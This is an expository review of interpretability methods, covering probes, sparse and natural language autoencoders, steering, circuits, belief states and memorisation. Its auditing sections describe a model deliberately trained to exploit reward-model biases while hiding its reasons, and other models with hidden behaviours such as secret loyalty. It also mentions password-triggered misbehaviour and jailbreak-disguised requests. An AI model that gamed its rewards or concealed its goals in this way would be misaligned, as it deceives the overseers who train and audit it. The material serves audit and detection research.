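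For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on separate validation data, because trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score would have rewarded luck. They chose first from the baselines alone, then with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or many labels were wrong.

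They often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 after translation into French. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Although its label mentioned living rooms, the feature responded mainly to the English phrase.

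Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders when classifiers could use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw something similar when they took each feature's highest value across the text, which raised the share of tasks that autoencoders won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task that matters for safety, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, and made some alarming-looking ones harmless by asking only for a word count. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training set, and a linear probe still scored above 0.999. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together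 could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoder probes did worse partly because the autoencoder lost information. A probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.001 lower than the ordinary probe on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap between autoencoder probes and the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues also suspect that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe.

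The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful from the harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final probes, so the linear probe's score is partly due to the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets this way, but later found that logistic regression could have exposed the same flaws.

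### Steering towards a known concept

Autoencoders are better at steering than they seemed in 2025, though still worse than prompting the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) showed this using a benchmark from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

AxBench tests both detection and steering on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction while a researcher pushes it towards an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model gives the response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

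score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, as happens with a model that can talk only about the bridge.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
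| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection scores are weaker evidence about the methods than they seem, because a classifier that only counted words, without using the model at all, scored 0.914. A language model wrote the positive examples, and its writing style probably made them easy to recognise.

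Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels were hurting autoencoders' performance. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then steered with the 50 best matches. On several sites, these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

This comparison favors autoencoders. AxBench fixed its list of concepts before testing each method, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. Their labels were also simpler, and prompting scored higher with them too. LoRA might have as well, but its score came from the original concepts. Still, the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels, so choosing better features helped. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products, because steering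 damages the model in a controlled way, but they think it is more useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

### Locating circuits and variables

The best recent results on finding circuits came from combining methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), successful entrants in a competition combined several estimates of which parts of a model mattered, or discarded parts whose effects were unstable. The competition used *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four kinds of task, including arithmetic and school science questions, and models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

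To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. They then measure how far the model still prefers the right answer:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m is the right answer's score minus the score of the answer to the other prompt. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 when everything is replaced. A circuit with an m of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best result.

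The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits (lower is better). Replacing connections one at a time gives their exact individual effects, but this method did far worse in Qwen-2.5, scoring 0.49. It is also so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, and it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together. On harder science questions, the gradient method scored 0.22 in Llama and a simpler version of it scored 0.18, so neither found the mechanism as cleanly.

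The other half of the benchmark is about finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the 1 that people carry when adding 17 and 25. A researcher takes the supposed carry signal from a sum that needs no carrying, such as 30 + 47, and inserts it while the model adds 17 and 25. If the signal is the carry, the model should answer 32.

The strongest method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions until swapping them has the predicted effect. Other methods chose from existing units. One variable tested in Gemma-2-2B was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question. Averaged over layers, swaps had the predicted effect 76% of the time with trained directions, 63% with selected raw numbers from the residual stream, 54% with autoencoder features and 43% with the whole stream. Autoencoder features did no better than raw numbers on most of the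 other variables either. This doesn't mean each raw number stands for something, because the method could select many at once.

Trained directions have an advantage here because they learn from the same kind of swap that the test uses. They also depend on the researcher's hypothesis about what the model computes. For the carry, they reached only 54% in Llama and did no better than chance in Gemma, possibly because these models don't carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to, judging by its attribution graph for 36 + 59. But the models might also represent the carry in a form that linear directions can't capture. In the later competition, methods with nonlinear parts were substantially better at locating variables.

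### Finding a goal nobody has described

A general-purpose method should be most useful when an investigator doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have tested this with a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created the exercise in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide its reasons. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

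AI agents later repeated the investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for suspicious text.

For their own version in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on ordinary data only. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original exercise. To succeed, they had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited the flaws of reward models. The researchers varied which tools the agents had:

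- **No training data.** Agents that could talk to the model and use the natural language autoencoder were able to find the hidden goal. The researchers had not seen this happen reliably with earlier tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, described its activations and found a mention of "known reward model biases".
- **All the training data.** Agents could search the data even without any access to the model's internals. Adding the natural language autoencoder increased their success rate.
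- **Only the data from the first stage.** Text search was enough, and the natural language autoencoder didn't help. Agents searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages of training because they expected the problem to be there.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the habit to reward models. The natural language autoencoder did make that connection, though it didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

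Some of the researchers' choices may have favoured the natural language autoencoder. Besides starting it as a copy of the test model, they applied it to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to choose that layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it, but this makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

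A different kind of tool did best in a broader test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The investigating agent was most effective with tools that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no access to its internals. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The model with the 52 biases learned partly from documents, so it may be an easy case. *AuditBench* appeared three months before Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't show how they would compare with the prompting tools.

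### Why the winner changes

| Task | Best method in these tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | Linear probe or difference between averages | Labelled examples |
| Steer towards a known concept | Prompting | A model that follows instructions |
| Find a circuit | Gradient-based estimates, alone or combined | Pairs of prompts |
| Locate a variable | Trained directions | A hypothesis and pairs of prompts |
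| Find a hidden goal without training data | Natural language autoencoder | A trained describer for that model |
| Find a hidden goal from documents about it | Text search | The documents |
| Find varied hidden behaviours | Prompts from other models | Conversation with the model |

Much of the difference comes from whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it. A probe uses those examples directly, while an autoencoder learns its features without them. In AxBench, using examples only to pick the feature raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So in many cases the autoencoder had a usable feature, but choosing by label missed it.

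Peng, Movva and colleagues use this distinction in *Position* to defend sparse autoencoders, which they think are weaker for acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering unknown ones. Their view fits the question-mark feature, which nobody was looking for. It fits the 2026 audit less well, because the target was unknown and the sparse autoencoder still didn't help.

Labels can also be misleading. In one of the 113 tasks, judging whether sentences were grammatical, about a quarter of the labels were wrong according to a vote of three language models. On the sentences with those labels, a classifier that used one autoencoder feature gave the right answer considerably more often than logistic regression. The autoencoder had learned the feature without the labels, so their errors hadn't affected it.

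A method that is good at reading a concept may be bad at changing it. Linear probes were nearly the best at detection in AxBench and nearly the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept adds c to the first of two numbers, and something unrelated adds the same random amount n to both:

activation = (c + n, n)

The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which removes n and leaves c, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), which is the direction the difference between averages would find. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

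Prompting has a different advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. In AxBench, the average steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 in the larger one, while scores for other methods changed much less. This advantage is of limited use to an auditor if the model's answers conceal the reasons for its behavior.

The choice of layer can also change which method does best. In another test on the science questions, Mueller and colleagues tried to change which answer letter Gemma gave. Averaged over layers, trained directions succeeded 88% of the time and swapping the whole stream succeeded 63% of the time. At each method's best layer, trained directions succeeded 94% of the time and swapping the whole stream 100%. Near the end of a model, the stream may contain little besides the answer, so swapping all of it works well there,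 even though it is the crudest method. A circuit has to connect parts across many layers, so reading a single layer can't replace it.

### Three meanings of "general"

People who call a method general may mean that it works on any model. Probes, trained directions and gradient-based estimates come close, since they need only suitable examples and access to the model's internals. Researchers can also train sparse and natural language autoencoders for many models, but they usually have to train a new one for each model. The Jacobian lens takes fewer resources to fit, but it did badly on GPT-2. Prompting doesn't require access to the weights.

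They may instead mean that the method can answer any question. Activation oracles come closest, because researchers can ask them anything in plain English, but no method yet answers all kinds of questions reliably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to build better oracles by starting from the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations. This worked better than starting from an untrained copy of Claude Opus 4.6. But first training the model to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well. After too much of that training, some oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. A probe can answer almost any yes-or-no question for which someone has good examples, but each new question requires a new probe.

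Finally, a method may be general in the sense that researchers can use it without a hypothesis. This rules out probes and trained directions, which are trained to find a concept chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders, lenses and natural language autoencoders qualify, but each limits what a researcher can discover. A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training data, and the standard lenses miss concepts that have no single token. Natural language autoencoders have the best result so far on a target that nobody had described to the investigator, but an auditor still has to choose which layer to read.

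## What a model's internals reveal about the data it learned from

In the audits of the model with 52 planted biases, searching the training documents sometimes worked better than any tool that reads activations. A language model gets its knowledge from its training text, so someone who knows the text may be able to predict much of what the model will do. Conversely, someone who studies the model's internals might learn something about the text, or about the world that produced it.

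### Why a good predictor resembles its data

Suppose the next token follows an underlying distribution p, and the model gives each possible token x the probability q(x). The model's average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

This follows from writing log q(x) as log p(x) − log (p(x) / q(x)). The first part is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If the next word is "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time, the entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a 50% probability has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits is divergence.

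Training can lower only the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the process that wrote the text. If that divergence reached zero, the two would assign the same probability to any given continuation, and explaining the model's output would mean explaining the text. If a prompt is the first half of a letter from a nineteenth-century sea captain, someone who has read many such letters can probably predict the second half better than someone who has studied attention heads.

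This is good advice for anyone trying to understand a single answer, but a model's internals are still useful. Developers train chat models further after they have learned to predict text, often by rewarding some answers over others, and the resulting models are no longer meant to match any body of writing. The loss also doesn't show how a model arrives at its probabilities.

The loss is an average too, so it can hide rare failures. A model could predict perfectly except on one token in 100,000, where it gives 99% of the probability to a nonsense word and cuts the probability of everything else to a hundredth of what it should be. On those tokens the loss rises by log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaged over all the text, the rise is about 0.00005 nats, too small to notice. The divergence also weights each text by how often it occurs, so text that never occurs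 in training has no weight, and a low loss gives no assurance about a situation unlike anything in the data.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

The same reasoning supports a more specific prediction about a model's internals. Suppose a diary contains one word a day, "sun" or "rain", and the weather has two hidden states, settled and unsettled. The word is "rain" 10% of the time in the settled state and 70% of the time in the unsettled state. Each day there is an 80% chance that the state stays the same. A reader starts by giving each state a 50% chance, and then reads "rain".

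1. The reader multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of "rain" in it. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for settled and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for unsettled.
2. Dividing by the total, 0.4, gives 12.5% and 87.5%.
3. The spell may switch before the next entry, so the chance of settled weather tomorrow is 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 27.5%. The chance of unsettled weather is 72.5%.

The probability of "rain" tomorrow is now 0.275 × 0.1 + 0.725 × 0.7, or about 54%, up from 40%. The pair of probabilities (27.5%, 72.5%) is the reader's belief state, which contains everything from the past entries that helps predict future ones.

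Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where η is the old belief state and x is the new token. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing x and moving from one state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the bottom line is just the total that makes the new probabilities sum to one.

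When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the current state. Shai and colleagues chose a process with three states and three tokens whose possible belief states form an intricate fractal. They trained a small transformer on its output and used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The regression's outputs formed the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

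A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token and differed only in their predictions for later tokens. The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched differences in the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the model retained information that it would need only later, although its training objective was to predict the next token. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from every layer.

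These results show that beliefs can be decoded, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model had a mechanism for updating them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found such a mechanism in transformers trained on a similar family of processes. The transformers' attention heads compute an approximate update that can process many tokens in parallel, and this approximation predicts details of the attention pattern.

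### From toy processes to English

Ordinary text depends on far more than three hidden states. A model has to track the topic, the language, the speaker and much else, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) tested how a transformer handles this by merging the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, so that nothing in the data showed there were five. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions. Even when the processes influenced one another in ways that made separate tracking less accurate, the models tracked them separately at first and added dimensions only later.

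If large models also track variables separately, that would help explain why researchers can find separate directions for separate concepts. Tracking 20 variables of this kind separately would take 40 dimensions, while tracking them jointly would take about 3.5 billion.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used training text closer to English. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. A new model with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone. A linear probe on this model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

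Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on having learned the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52% on the same documents. The two models did equally well up to the first change of direction in a document, which suggests the gap comes from having learned which changes are possible. The main model had also arranged the eight states in a circle, and the correct order fitted its activations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Days of the week also follow one another in a fixed cycle, so models may come to arrange them in a ring in the same way.

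Evidence from a model trained on real text is much weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) selected 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might form a triangle or a similar shape. A real belief state should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did (although one caption in the paper contradicts this). Only one of the five also had a positive result when Levinson steered the model with it. That group, which seems to be about first, second and third person, failed the more demanding version of the prediction test, and its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

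### Boards, maps and orbits

In a game such as Othello, the hidden state is the position on the board. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves, and by 2023 they could read the whole board from its activations with a linear probe. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the accuracy as over 99%. It also cites the finding that Llama-2 represents places and dates along linear directions. Many people took these results as proof that language models build a model of the world.

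*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) later tested whether such a model is coherent, using transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The best of them chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included streets with physically impossible orientations, and they concluded that the transformer's model of the city was incoherent.

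In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the same transformer. They could decode nearly every intersection with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position from one intersection to another near the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, against 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model also represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

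The impossible streets came mainly from the model losing track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. On long routes unlike those in training, the signal for the current position weakened, and interference sometimes made the model act as if it were somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The 2024 study was right that the model's behaviour was unreliable, but behaviour alone couldn't show whether the map was wrong or the model was using it badly.

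This good map depended on training the model on random walks, which visit every corner of the city. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 17% of the intersections to the same standard from a model of the same size trained on near-shortest routes, which are more like real taxi journeys. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed coherence tests that a model trained on championship games failed. Human writing is more like the championship games, since people write about what interests them and leave out the rest. A model trained on such writing may therefore have a detailed picture of some parts of the world and only fragments of others.

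Even a model that predicts well after training on plentiful data may not have learned the right law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits in many solar systems, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then briefly trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

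In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise in training to stop errors from building up. Given a long history of positions, their model fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler would have. When it could see only the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does.

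Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model with a long history can avoid working out the acceleration, a, because the shape of the orbit gives the planet's next position. So the orbits alone did not determine what the model would learn. Even someone who knew the data perfectly would have had to look inside the model to find out whether it had learned ellipses, forces or neither.

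### How much text the weights can hold

A model could also predict its training text well by memorising it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model can compress a sequence to 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404.

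As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues compare a model of this size with its 15 trillion tokens of training text, which they put at around 7 terabytes. The model could store about 0.05% of that, or 0.002 bits per token, even if it stored nothing else.

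The models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, so the figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation. The rate also depends on what a model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight based on earlier work, with the lower figure coming from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a different set-up with random labels. All of these estimates imply a capacity far smaller than the training text.

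Nobody will recover the whole training set from a model's weights, however good the methods become. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With more data than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. It also became harder to tell whether a given passage had been in the training data. The researchers' formula predicts that for current language models, a standard loss-based test for this would do no better than chance on an average passage. But Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from their data. A model may still store, word for word, a text that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

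### Tracing behaviour back to documents

An auditor who finds a strange behaviour may want to know which documents caused it. Tracing a behaviour to its sources, called training-data attribution, requires access to the training data as well as the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that look for verbatim matches from methods that estimate a document's influence. Matching is fast and easy to check, but it misses documents that influenced the model without sharing the wording of its output, and the model may have learned a shared phrase from another source.

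The direct way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in loss on an output ≈ (1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ d

n is the number of training documents. g lists how the loss on the output would change with each weight, and d lists the same for the loss on the document. H describes how those slopes change as the weights move. A positive result means that removing the document would make the output less likely.

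A model with one weight shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the weight is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by least squares, which gives their average, 3. The same approximation predicts that removing the 6 would lower the weight to 2, but retraining would give 1.5. The error shrinks when each example is a smaller part of the data, but neural networks are much less regular than this model. For 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it too. The method also gives duplicates scores that are too low. If a thousand documents teach a model the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each scores near zero even though together they explain the behaviour.

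Sometimes researchers only need to know what kind of training document to look for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder pointed to a cause in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from very slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. It still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

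This suggested that someone had translated prompts into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs like this. Because the guess was so specific, finding them is strong evidence that they caused the behavior, although only training a model without them would prove it. The autoencoder did not identify any documents, and people had to think of the explanation themselves.

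### Learning what people didn't know

If a model has found a pattern in its data that people have missed, people might be able to learn it by studying the model. In 2019, Evan Hubinger described a proposal by Chris Olah to use AI this way, called microscope AI. People would train a powerful model to predict something, study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, rather than letting the model act in the world. This would avoid some of the risks of giving an AI goals and power, but it requires much better interpretability than anyone has now, and a model that has learned something true. Studying the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues to discover gravity, for example, would have produced a nonsensical result.

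An early success involved AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and so may have learned concepts unknown to human players. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all of them became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The group was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers also didn't have to put the concepts into words, since the grandmasters learned from examples.

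The best scientific case from 2026 is probably a January report by Goodfire and the company Prima Mente on a model trained on DNA data that could help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. By studying the model's internals, they found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they describe as a new class of biomarker. This is more impressive than recovering the tree of life from Evo 2, because biologists already had the tree. Other researchers can check the finding by measuring fragment lengths without the model, and they will need to, because the way a laboratory collects and stores blood can also affect the fragments.

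### Estimating how often a model would do something rare

Rare failures are a problem for testing as well as training. If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a developer who tries 10,000 prompts will probably not see the failure, but a product with a billion users will produce it constantly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the output to appear. They tested methods on tokens that small transformers would produce about once in every 100,000 to one billion inputs, and gave each method only enough computing power to run about 65,000 inputs.

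Importance sampling changes the inputs to make a rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the altered inputs produce the output one time in ten, and each input that does so is 100,000 times rarer under the original distribution than under the altered one. The estimated probability is then 0.1 / 100,000, or one in a million.

Wu and Hilton's other approach records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them, even if none of those inputs produces the rare output. One version splits each final activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the researchers can work out how many of these would lead to the rare output.

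Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that cause the output. If a model misbehaved only when it saw a secret password, a search would be unlikely to find the password, but a method based on internals might still detect that the model could misbehave. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation is too crude to do this, because it assumes that rare activations are recombinations of common ones.

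*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, dealt with larger models and more realistic requests. For each prompt in a small test set, the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer, even when the model didn't give one. They then used the highest of these to predict the worst case among up to a thousand times as many prompts. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so it is much easier to apply. But it assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set, and an attacker's prompts would not.

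## How much information an internal state holds and how much can be read

A model computes every activation from its weights and the text it has processed so far, so an activation can't contain anything about the world that neither of these supplied. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which applies to any computation. If Y is a fact about the world, X the prompt, W the weights and h an activation, then

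I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X, W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a user writes that their sister is moving to Lyon. The activations may reflect that Lyon is in France, which the model learned in training. But if neither the prompt nor the weights give any clue to the sister's name, no method can find it in the activations, and a tool that reports a name has made it up.

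An activation could still hold much less than this limit allows. Attention averages many positions together, and rescaling the stream discards its overall size, so it seems likely that much of the prompt is lost.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that almost nothing gets lost. They prove that, with probability one, no two prompts give a model the same final-layer state at the last token. The proof has several conditions:

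- The model is a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its parts are all very smooth functions (real-analytic, in mathematical terms). Many common activation functions qualify, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner, does not.
- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

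The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes an attention head pick out the first token on which the prompts differ, which gives them different final states. The probability of the weights being in that set is still zero after gradient descent.

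Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models and found no two prompts with the same state. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to recover prompts from GPT-2's activations. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. SipIt needed the states at every position. In principle the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but they leave efficient recovery from that state alone to future work.

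*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly with a different search. SipIt recovered all of its test prompts and was far faster.

The proof assumes that activations have unlimited precision, which no computer provides. A state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,856 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must share a state. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, though, so two real texts may never share one.

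von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested precision directly on Llama 3 and Qwen models. No sampled prompts shared a state at full precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. The proof also doesn't cover training that uses low-precision updates or clips large gradients, both of which are common.

A state can also be unique to a prompt but hard to tell from other states. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same text and measured how far apart the states were. In trained models, beyond the first few layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, a difference measured at 16 tokens would fall to about a twelfth by token 1,024. The variation caused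 by the later text stayed about the same size, so the prompt's effect became harder to pick out. This doesn't contradict Nikolaou and colleagues, because the states still differ, but someone reading a state late in a long conversation may not be able to detect the difference.

### Why a perfect copy explains so little

The one-to-one result also holds for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model can't answer a question or finish a sentence, but its last state still determines the prompt. So the result isn't evidence of what a model has learned to do.

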